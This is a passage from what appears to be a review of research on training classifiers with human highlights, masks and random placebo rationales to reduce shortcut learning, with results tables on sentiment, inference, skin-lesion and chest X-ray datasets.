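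In one of their six datasets, they planted the director's name from the running example, putting "spielberg" at the start of every favourable film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every unfavourable one. They inserted one of the two names at random in each test review. BERT trained on labels alone averaged 50% on this test, no better than guessing, and got almost every review in its worst group wrong.

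The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on five of the datasets. The earlier alternatives are a smoothed-gradient version of the 2017 loss and two methods that limit how much the prediction itself can change when the masked inputs change. The researchers did not run those two methods on the film reviews.

| Dataset | Labels only | 2017 loss | Best earlier alternative | Best new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
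| Digits with grey squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with planted squares | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with planted names | 0.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions with real patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
| Plant images, backgrounds masked | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

The new loss has the highest score in every row, but the last column reports the best of three variants, and no single variant was best in every row. Results also varied widely between runs. On the film reviews, the standard deviation was 12 points for the best new variant and 25 for the best alternative. For the sixth dataset, photographs from ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues measured how much the model relied on relevant regions compared with masked ones. The score was 48.5 with labels only, 51.6 with the 2017 loss, and 68.5 with the best new variant.

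Different measures may explain why the gain on real skin lesions seems to conflict with Friedrich and colleagues' result. They measured overall accuracy on images without patches, whereas Ghitu and colleagues report accuracy on the worst of three groups, one of which consists of benign lesions with patches. The 2017 loss raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that it had made the model insensitive to the relevant parts of the image as well as the masked ones. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) guards against this in networks that classify graphs. Its penalty divides the gradient on irrelevant nodes by the total gradient, so shrinking every gradient equally does not reduce the penalty.

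Ghitu and colleagues also question findings that a few masks are enough. When they removed masks without changing other settings, worst-group accuracy barely changed for any method that used weight decay. They suspect that weight decay, which needs no human input, produced much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to masks. When they reduced weight decay in proportion to the masks, the 2017 loss got worse quickly as masks became scarcer. On the digits, the variant that calculates a limit used no weight decay and kept its accuracy until no masks were left. Mask quality also mattered. Enlarging the masks so that they covered relevant pixels did the most damage, while shrinking them did little.

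### Pairs instead of masks

A mask works only if the spurious feature occupies inputs separate from those that carry the real signal. It doesn't help with the colour of a digit, because the coloured pixels also form the digit. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of examples that have the same label and differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same digit in red and in green.

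Each training step has two updates. The first makes the network's features contribute in the same way to the prediction for both members of a pair. It also keeps examples with different labels apart, since the features could otherwise be made to match by treating every input alike. The second is the ordinary update from labelled data. If the network predicts different labels for the two members of too many pairs, the method scales the second update down to a fraction of the first. This scaling makes a large difference on two of the three datasets. Without it, accuracy was 10.2% on coloured digits and 33.1% on the worst group of bird photographs, slightly worse than training on labels alone.

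| Test | Labels only | Best alternative | With pairs | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, accuracy | 16.1 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 1,208 |
| Birds, worst group | 37.9 | 56.7 | 86.3 | 124 |
| Faces, worst group | 47.8 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 1,208 |

In the coloured digits, colour usually matched the label in training and usually conflicted with it in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible score was 75%. The leading alternative on this data recolours the training images. In the bird data (Waterbirds-100), every waterbird in training appears over water and every land bird over land. Surner and colleagues made the pairs by swapping backgrounds. The best alternative on the bird data uses language to steer the network's attention. A method similar to the 2017 loss penalizes attention outside a box around the bird, and it reached at most 56.1%.

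Pairs therefore beat boxes by 30 points, but the comparison is uneven. The figures for the alternatives come from earlier papers, so none of those methods had access to the 124 pairs. Each pair includes a bird on the "wrong" background, which the training set lacks. The comparison omits the obvious plain-data baseline, which would be 124 labelled photographs of such birds. Surner and colleagues also chose their settings using labelled data that broke the correlation, and a team with such data could train on it.

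In the face data, the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, but the data already contain some exceptions to the link between gender and hair colour. On these data, JTT, a method that trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, reached 81.1% without any pairs. The best alternative, at 92.3%, relies on labels for both gender and hair colour. The pairs were also poorer, because Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change each person's gender and it often changed other things too.

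Even a small number of pairs helped a lot. With 40 pairs, accuracy was 67.6% on the digits, 83.9% on the birds and 67.5% on the faces.

### Knowing the answer in advance

In the planted tests, the experimenters knew exactly what the shortcut was. A single instruction to ignore the grey squares produces masks for all 60,000 training images in Decoy MNIST, so the number of masks is a poor measure of human effort. The count also leaves out the work of discovering the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava automate part of that work for text by having a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose suspicious patterns. Each proposal comes with short code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. A person who judged a pattern spurious could, in principle, use that code to find every affected example.

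Someone who knows a shortcut this precisely may not need a penalty. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that removing the spurious feature from the data is simpler and more effective. Ross and colleagues had anticipated this argument but preferred a soft penalty, because people's masks may be imprecise, and deleting what they cover would then destroy useful evidence.

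Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared the two approaches in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by placing images of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planting three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a background correlated with the label and a colour cast over the whole image. Training on additional copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average. Penalties on the model's explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using accuracy on such images. The penalties made the explanations look better, moving up to 14 points more of the highlighting onto the clothing. A better-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut. Neither approach did much against the colour cast, which cropping cannot remove.

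These gains are far smaller than those on Decoy MNIST. One likely reason is that the planted features matched the label in 50% to 95% of the training images, so the labeled data already included some exceptions, while Decoy MNIST's training data had none.

That absence also prevents a fair comparison between corrections and plain data from the same source. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) lists collecting vast quantities of data as one of the usual ways to resolve an ambiguous problem. But when every training image has a square that matches its label, more such images cannot help, as with the two-feature classifier. A correction that outperforms labels alone on this test has therefore outperformed a baseline that more of the same data could not improve.

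Tao and Shokri ran one experiment in which more of the same data could help. They trained networks on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, both with rectangular bodies, and tested them on the heads alone. Their method uses marks on the distinctive part of each head, and alternates between training the network on the labels and making its features for the whole drawing resemble its features for the marked part. With 50 marked drawings, it scored 77.2%. Training on labels alone scored 58.7% with 50 drawings, 76.4% with 500 and 84.6% with 1,000. The 2017 loss scored 61.6% with 50 drawings, but overall it was no better than labels alone.

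Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a box around part of an image at 3.6 cents. If a marked drawing needs both, 50 of them cost $2.40, compared with $6.00 for the 500 labelled drawings that gave about the same accuracy. At these prices, marks save money only if they reduce the number of examples needed by more than a factor of four. Across their experiments, Tao and Shokri report reductions by a factor of three to ten, with the largest when data were scarcest.

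## Experiments that add human highlights to real text

In ordinary text nobody knows in advance where the shortcuts are, so people usually mark the evidence for a label rather than the spurious features. Researchers then train a model twice on the same labelled documents, once with the highlights and once without, and test both versions on data from other sources. The version without highlights gets no extra training data to match the additional human work, so a gain from highlights does not show whether a team should pay for highlights or for more labels.

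### Three ways to use a highlight

Zaidan and colleagues worked with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to place every training review at least a set distance on the correct side of zero. For each highlighted phrase they made a contrast example, which is a copy of the review without that phrase. An unfavourable review should score as less unfavourable once "dreadful" is gone, so they added the requirement

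y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here x is the review, v is the copy, w is the list of word weights, and y is the label (+1 or −1). The margin μ sets how far the score must move, and the slack ξ lets the classifier fall short with a penalty. Since x and v differ only in the deleted words, the requirement directly constrains only those words' weights. "Spielberg" may keep some weight, but the classifier relies on it less once "dreadful" has a large weight.

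A second approach extracts the evidence before classifying. One network learns from human highlights to pick out the relevant words, and another predicts the label from those words alone. If the extractor leaves out "Spielberg", the name cannot affect the answer. But the extractor may also leave out useful text. When Zaidan and colleagues trained an ordinary SVM on only the highlighted phrases, it did worse than one trained on everything except those phrases. A milder version, the joint method, trains a single network to predict both the label and the highlights, and lets it read the whole text.

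The third approach is explanation regularization, which in these experiments takes the form

total loss = label loss + λ × distance(model's importance scores, human importance scores)

The human score is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. Suppose the annotator marked "dreadful" but not "Spielberg", and the model's scores for them are 0.3 and 0.9. If the distance is the average absolute difference, it is (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 for these two words. The right-for-the-right-reasons loss only lowers importance on masked inputs, whereas this loss also raises it on marked words. It also treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, so an annotator who skims a paragraph and misses some evidence teaches the model to ignore that evidence.

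### From film reviews to other reviews

Katakkar and colleagues tested the joint method and extraction on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. They used BERT and a newer pretrained network, ELECTRA (2020). The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Test data | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extraction |
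|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Counterfactually edited film reviews | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

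Extraction produced very large gains on Amazon and Yelp, adding 14.2 points for BERT on Amazon and 15.7 for ELECTRA on Yelp, but both models did slightly worse with it on tweets. Averaged over the five new sources, extraction added 2.6 points for BERT and 6.0 for ELECTRA.

It is also unclear how much of this the highlights contributed. With extraction, the final classifier reads only a few phrases, while the ordinary one reads up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shortening long reviews might help even without human highlights, and the experiment did not test this. The joint method gives a cleaner comparison, since without highlights it reduces to the ordinary classifier. Its average gains were 2.2 points for BERT and 3.2 for ELECTRA.

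Katakkar and colleagues also tested the 2007 contrast examples on new sources. Highlights raised a linear SVM's score from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon. Adding more labels from the same source did not produce comparable gains. The SVM scored 72.0% on Yelp when trained on 300 highlighted reviews, compared with 55.7% when trained on 1,200 unhighlighted ones. The theory predicts this result when extra data repeat the same correlations.

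But the baseline looks too weak to support a strong conclusion. It scored only 75.2% on film reviews from its own source, while Zaidan and colleagues had reached 86.9% with 800 unhighlighted reviews from the same collection. Zaidan and colleagues tuned their settings, whereas Katakkar and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. Highlights might have improved a better-tuned SVM by less.

### Sentence pairs

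The same experiment gave no general gain on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Katakkar and colleagues trained on 6,318 highlighted pairs in which the second sentence either followed from the first or contradicted it. On MNLI, ELECTRA's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 86.5 with labels only, 81.9 with the joint method and 77.1 with extraction. BERT's scores, in the same order, were 69.7, 68.1 and 69.8. On pairs that people had edited, the joint method helped BERT by about four points but didn't help ELECTRA.

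Their explanation starts with the share of distinct words that annotators marked at least once, which was about 21% in the film reviews and about 80% in the sentence pairs. "Dreadful" is negative in almost any film review, but "sleeping" contradicts a sentence about a swimming dog and follows from one about a napping dog, so marking it helps little with other pairs.

The marks may even have encouraged models to use the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for. Marked words in the two sentences overlapped much more when the second sentence followed from the first than when it contradicted it, and this difference was larger than the one for the full sentences.

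The vocabulary argument fits the contrast between the two tasks better than the results within the sentiment task. Words marked in the film reviews were less common in the Amazon reviews, and kept their usual label less often, than in the single sentences. Yet extraction helped BERT most on the Amazon reviews and slightly hurt it on the single sentences.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found a gain on sentence pairs when they regularized attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the pair. The target gave equal attention to every word that annotators had marked or used in a written explanation, and none to the rest. BERT has 12 sets of these weights, called heads, in its final layer, and supervising three of them worked best.

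| Test data | BERT, labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, same source | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, genres matched to its training data | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MNLI, other genres | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI, deliberately difficult pairs | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The MNLI gains were under one point, but with 25 runs per condition they were statistically significant. The HANS gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and there was no gain on ANLI. Shuffling the target among the words of each sentence gave lower accuracy than no supervision, so the choice of words mattered here. On DeBERTa, a stronger model from 2020, the in-distribution gain shrank from 0.40 points to 0.10.

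The changes in attention suggest that highlights could help by shifting the model's attention toward the first sentence, without tying any word to a label. A known shortcut in SNLI is to guess the label from the second sentence alone, which often works. In the ordinary BERT, about 23% of the final layer's attention went to the first sentence and the marker that ends it. Supervising all 12 heads raised this to 51%. The accuracy gain on the hard subset, where guessing from the second sentence fails, was twice as large as on SNLI overall.

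Katakkar and colleagues noted the conflict with their own result and suggested that the training method might explain it. Stacey and colleagues also had almost ninety times as many annotated pairs (550,152). If that many were necessary, the gain was small for the human effort involved.

### Highlights that leave out the evidence

Some highlights do not contain enough information to support their labels. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested this in *What to Learn, and How* by giving a trained BERT only the highlighted text. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, its accuracy rose from 68% with the full passage to 74% with the highlights alone. The highlights helped overall, but BERT still got 26% of the questions wrong, and it had answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full passage.

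One of their examples comes from FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's highlight left out the statement that the company belongs to the Wanda Group, and the claim is hard to reject without it.

On MultiRC, reading only the highlights stopped helping once Carton and colleagues had deleted about 40% of the marked words at random, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. This matters for training because a standard extractor treats missing and superfluous words as equal errors. The researchers suggest that sentiment may be different, because reviewers often express their verdict many times and the highlights probably contain redundant evidence, so an annotator can miss one telling phrase and still mark another.

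Sentence-pair highlights have another defect. Annotators followed different instructions for different labels, so the pattern of highlights can reveal the label. After training on highlighted text as well as full text, BERT scored nearly 100% when given only the human highlights. Carton and colleagues attribute this score mostly to these patterns, which a model can't use on new text that nobody has highlighted.

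They then made the extractor penalize omissions more heavily, select whole sentences where that made sense, and tag unimportant words instead of hiding them. Accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Task | BERT, labels only | Standard extraction with highlights | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
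| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Standard extraction lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The modified versions beat labels alone on all three, although the gain on sentence pairs was not statistically significant and each figure is the best of 36 or 72 configurations. Ignoring highlights that didn't let BERT answer correctly did not help, perhaps because it left less data to learn from. These results help explain why highlights fail, but all the tests were in distribution, so they don't show that better highlights would help on out-of-distribution data.

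### Eighteen versions of one idea

Explanation regularization requires choosing how to measure each word's importance to the model and how to measure the distance between those importance scores and the human scores. Joshi and colleagues compared three importance measures and six distances using BigBird, a 2020 network that can process long documents. The first importance measure multiplies each input by its gradient, the second uses attention weights, and the third trains a separate extractor to produce the scores.

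Absolute difference is stricter than order loss. It penalizes any departure from 1 for marked words or 0 for unmarked words, while order loss only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one. If the marked word "dreadful" scores 0.3 and the unmarked word "Spielberg" scores 0.9, order loss is (0.3/0.9 − 1)² = 0.44. If the score for "Spielberg" falls to 0.2, order loss drops to zero, but the average absolute difference is still 0.45.

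The table shows selected results, averaged over three runs. The sentiment models were trained on short film reviews, and the inference models on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with highlights. Sentiment figures are accuracy in percent, and inference figures are F1 scores averaged over the labels.

| Importance measure and distance | Short film reviews (same source) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (same source) | MNLI |
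|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

All 18 versions scored within about a point of the model without highlights on short film reviews, but on new sources they ranged from gains of several points to a drop of 15. Order loss with gradients gave the best result on MNLI and one of the worst on long film reviews, so a loss that helps on one task can hurt on another.

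A team could hardly have told these versions apart before deployment. Cross-entropy with the extractor and another gradient version, which used a distance called KL divergence, both scored 92.89% on the development data. On long film reviews, the first scored 74.7% and the second 93.0%. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) also trained models on short film-review texts and found that no in-domain measure correlated with accuracy on other sentiment datasets. Those measures included agreement with human highlights, which explanation regularization is supposed to improve.

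The method is still unreliable with newer networks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) regularized attention in four models on 14 tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 cases: six tasks for BERT, six for GPT-Neo (2021), seven for Pythia (2023) and eight for ModernBERT (2024).

The nine-point gain on MNLI also needs scrutiny because the model without highlights performed poorly. It scored 76.2 on its source dataset, whereas Stacey and colleagues' BERT model reached about 90% accuracy on SNLI and gained less than a point on MNLI from highlights. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) started with a model that scored 90.5% on e-SNLI. Adding losses for agreement with human highlights and for faithful explanations lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 74.1% on MNLI and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS. Across these three studies, highlights helped most where the baseline was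 weakest. Better ordinary training might therefore have produced some of the gain in Joshi and colleagues' experiment.

Results on contrast sets follow the same pattern. With gradients and absolute difference, the share of sets that the model got entirely right rose from 73.9% to 81.5% for film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% for inference.

### A list in place of individual marks

Joshi and colleagues next replaced the individual highlights with a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, merged from two existing sentiment dictionaries. They marked every word in the training reviews that appeared on the list. This covered 93% of the reviews without anyone having to read them.

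| Importance measure (absolute difference) | Source of marks | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast sets entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Individual highlights | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Gradient | Word list | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| Attention | Individual highlights | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |
| Attention | Word list | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 83.5 |

On these tests the list did about as well as the individual marks, except on a set of artificial sentences that check single abilities, such as handling negation. There, only one of the six word-list models made fewer errors than the model without highlights. For ordinary reviews, though, the highlights seem to have taught the models mostly which words express sentiment in general. A team that can download a list of such words has little reason to pay annotators to highlight individual reviews. Such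 a list is harder to imagine for sentence pairs, where annotators marked most of the vocabulary.

A list can also name words to ignore. Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag any post that mentions certain groups, so Joshi and colleagues marked words such as "Muslim" and "gay" as unimportant and all other words as important. They trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum and tested on posts from Gab, a social network. Order loss raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8% and roughly halved the disparity in false alarms between groups. The other four distances they tried lowered accuracy and increased the disparity, probably because they also penalize low scores for every word not on the list, including "the", while order loss only requires the group names to rank lowest. On tweets, no version improved accuracy significantly.

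### When fewer highlights work better

If the information in highlights improves a model, more highlights should normally help more. Zaidan and colleagues found this pattern on in-distribution data. Highlighting half of their 1,600 training reviews improved performance by 3.2 points, and highlighting all of them improved it by 3.7.

The results differed on new sources, where highlights on a quarter of the reviews, or 300, were often enough and, strangely, sometimes worked better than highlights on all of them. With the joint method, Katakkar and colleagues found that this quarter raised BERT's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.3% on Amazon. Accuracy slipped to 84.6%, 84.0% and then 83.5% as they added the rest. On tweets, it rose from 70.6% without highlights to 77.8% with a quarter, then fell to 73.2% with all of them. ELECTRA gained 5.5 points on Yelp from the first quarter and almost nothing afterwards.

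Joshi and colleagues found an even less regular pattern with gradients and absolute difference. The first three rows below use reviews chosen at random. The last row uses reviews for which the ordinary model's highest importance scores were lowest. This was the best of their five selection methods overall.

| Test data | No highlights | 5% of reviews | 15% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
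| Amazon, random choice | 90.7 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
| Yelp, random choice | 92.1 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 94.6 |
| Long film reviews, random choice | 89.8 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| Long film reviews, selected | 89.8 | 96.5 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

Using about 350 random highlights worked better than using roughly 1,000 or 3,500 on all three sources, and the two larger sets did no better than using none. Chance may explain part of this, since the figures average only three runs and some varied by several points between runs.

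The training procedure may also explain part of the benefit. If only 5% of the data had highlights, few batches would contain many highlighted reviews, so Joshi and colleagues filled at least a third of every batch with them. At 5%, each highlighted review appeared nearly seven times as often as it otherwise would, compared with about twice as often at 15%. The experiment therefore changed the mix of training examples along with the number of highlights, and the highlight loss stayed strong even when highlights were scarce. Katakkar and colleagues suspected that using fewer highlights in their own experiments had accidentally improved the balance between the label loss and the highlight loss. In either case, part of the benefit could come from adding a loss term rather than from what people marked, and randomly chosen words might provide some of the same benefit.

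## Placebo tests with random highlights

Training with highlights gives the model information about which words matter, but it also adds a loss term that could raise accuracy even if the highlights were meaningless. A large network can memorize a few hundred reviews instead of learning what they have in common. Many things that interfere with memorizing, such as noise in the inputs or a penalty on large weights, improve its accuracy on other reviews. A gain from highlights therefore doesn't show that the annotators' choice of words contributed anything.

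A placebo rationale separates the effect of the loss term from the effect of the annotators' judgement. The loss and the number of marked words stay the same, but the words are chosen at random, so a review about Spielberg might have "cast" marked instead of "dreadful". Suppose a model scores 80% with labels only, 84% with random words and 85% with human highlights. The loss term then accounts for four points and the annotators' judgement for one. Random marks are free, so a team that paid annotators would gain only that one point from them.

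Random highlights can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% when trained on labels alone, 76% with random highlights added, and 82% with human highlights added. The choice of words would clearly matter, but the six-point gap between random and human highlights would overstate the benefit of human highlights, which add only two points over labels alone.

### Random words in ordinary text

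*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on BERT and DeBERTa with three attention targets. The human target favours words that people marked. The random target favours the same number of words, taken from unmarked text wherever possible, and the uniform target spreads attention over the whole text. The tasks were sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a comment supports or opposes something), with nine test sets from other sources.

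The table shows BERT's F1 scores averaged over the test sets for each task. The last two columns also average over five ways of measuring the distance from the target.

| Training data | Labels only | Uniform | Random words | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 film reviews | 44.5 | 42.5 | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| 200 film reviews | 44.0 | 43.5 | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| 500 film reviews | 51.8 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
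| All 1,472 film reviews | 75.5 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| 6,541 short film-review excerpts | 76.3 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| 14,102 posts (hate speech) | 60.0 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| 519 comments (stance) | 38.5 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 40.4 |

With 500 film reviews, highlighting random words raised the average by 21 points, slightly more than human highlights did. Neither made much difference with all 1,472 reviews. Human highlights did better than random ones on the short excerpts and on hate speech, but by less than 1.5 points, with three runs per condition.

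The jump at 500 reviews partly reflects failed training runs. The labels-only scores at that size had standard deviations of 17 to 24 points, so at least one of the three runs probably learned very little. Random words may have helped mainly by making such failures rarer. The uniform target did not have this effect, so adding an arbitrary loss term is not enough.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the regularization hinders overfitting by adding noise. To test this, they shuffled the training labels so that a model could only memorize individual examples. Without regularization, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The regularized models did not overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the words were chosen by humans or at random.

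Regularization could hurt DeBERTa's performance. After training on all the film reviews, the model averaged 78 on the other sources with labels only, 65 with human highlights and 64 with random words. The DeBERTa results need some caution, though, because many of the published scores for human highlights and random words are identical down to the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

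In Stacey and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs, shuffling the attention targets lowered accuracy below that of training on labels alone. The placebo result therefore may not extend to every task and training method.

### A shortcut made of punctuation

Human highlights did better than random words when Herrewijnen and colleagues added a strong shortcut. They altered the punctuation in a quarter, half or three-quarters of 500 film reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in favourable reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the same pattern, unaltered reviews and reviews with the pattern reversed.

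The table gives F1 scores for models trained with three-quarters of the reviews altered.

| Distance from the target | BERT, unaltered: random | BERT, unaltered: human | DeBERTa, unaltered: random | DeBERTa, unaltered: human | DeBERTa, reversed: random | DeBERTa, reversed: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 55 | 55 | 88 | 88 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention on unmarked words | 59 | 64 | 93 | 93 | 8 | 8 |
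| KL divergence | 62 | 82 | 93 | 93 | 6 | 6 |
| Absolute difference | 43 | 78 | 93 | 94 | 20 | 37 |
| Squared error | 57 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 6 | 6 |
| Order loss | 77 | 76 | 73 | 69 | 31 | 45 |

With squared error, human highlights raised BERT's score on unaltered reviews from 55 to 83, while random words raised it only to 57. The random target never included the planted punctuation, so both targets steered attention away from the shortcut. The human target also steered it towards the evidence, which seems to explain the larger gain. With order loss, however, random words did as well as human highlights.

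However, BERT scored 0 or 1 on reversed reviews, whatever the target. Highlights helped it recognize sentiment when the punctuation didn't indicate it, but the model still relied on punctuation when it did.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much data without highlights would have helped. Trained on labels alone, BERT scored 83 on unaltered reviews when half of the training reviews were altered, and 89 when a quarter were. Replacing 125 altered reviews with unaltered ones therefore helped as much as highlighting all 500.

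Switching to a better pretrained model helped more than either. DeBERTa scored 88 with labels only, higher than any version of BERT in the table. Adding highlights with the absolute-difference loss raised DeBERTa to 94 on unaltered reviews and from 5 to 37 on reversed ones, but highlighting random words produced much of both gains.

### Whether a model uses the marked words

If the words people mark really improve a model, the model should rely on them more after training. Researchers have often checked this with the same importance measure they used in the training loss, but agreement on that measure only shows that training reduced the loss. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* compared several measures on a BigBird model trained on short film-review excerpts. The scores below give the percent chance that a measure ranks a marked word above an unmarked one. ALTI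 and DecompX trace how information from each word passes through the network.

| Importance measure | Labels only | Trained on final-layer attention | Forced to match on all-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined over all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

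Ordinary training on final-layer attention more than doubled agreement on that measure but barely changed most of the others. This is possible because earlier layers mix information between words. By the final layer, the network's representation of "dreadful" can also carry information about "Spielberg", so a model that attends to "dreadful" can still be using "Spielberg".

The last column comes from a stricter procedure, which minimized the label loss while keeping the highlight loss close to its lowest achievable value. The models relied more on the marked words by every measure, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon. The ordinary version raised these scores slightly, to 95.1 and 84.1, largely because fewer of its 15 runs generalized badly.

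The only version that clearly relied more on the marked words did worse on new sources, which undermines the usual account of why highlights help. It doesn't prove that human evidence is a bad guide, since the annotators may have missed useful words, or the constraint may have forced the network to compute its answer in an awkward way.

Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly found that changing a model's attention did not change its explanations from SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution to a prediction. This was true even in the punctuation experiment, where human highlights clearly improved accuracy. Either the change in the model was subtle or SHAP failed to detect it.

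An earlier image study also found that accuracy and explanations could change independently. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training set for enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two imaging centres, compared with only 10% in the test set. They reversed a link between pneumonia and the direction of the X-ray in the same way. As controls, they built versions of both datasets without these links.

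The heart masks were a single circle that hid the edges of every image, while the pneumonia masks came from boxes around the diseased regions. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures how closely the masks match the regions that most influenced the prediction, according to a method called integrated gradients.

| Training method | Hearts: AUC | Hearts: overlap | Hearts, control: AUC | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia, control: AUC |
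|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Right-for-the-right-reasons loss | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

ActDiff trains the network so that its features for an image match those for a copy with a scrambled background. GradMask is another gradient penalty. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On the control datasets, masks gave almost no benefit and sometimes made performance much worse.

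Viviano and colleagues did not try random masks, but one of their follow-up experiments comes close to a placebo test. When they included much smaller weights for the ActDiff penalty in their search, the best weight for pneumonia was about one trillionth, and AUC was still 0.71. They suggest that small masks make the penalty powerful even at tiny weights. The learning rate from the same search was nearly 600 times lower than the labels-only model's, which seems to me a more likely source of the gain.

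Tuning the methods also depended on validation data in which the links were already reversed. When the validation data had the same links as the training data, no method scored above 0.43 on pneumonia, compared with 0.37 for labels only.

### Random regions in visual questions

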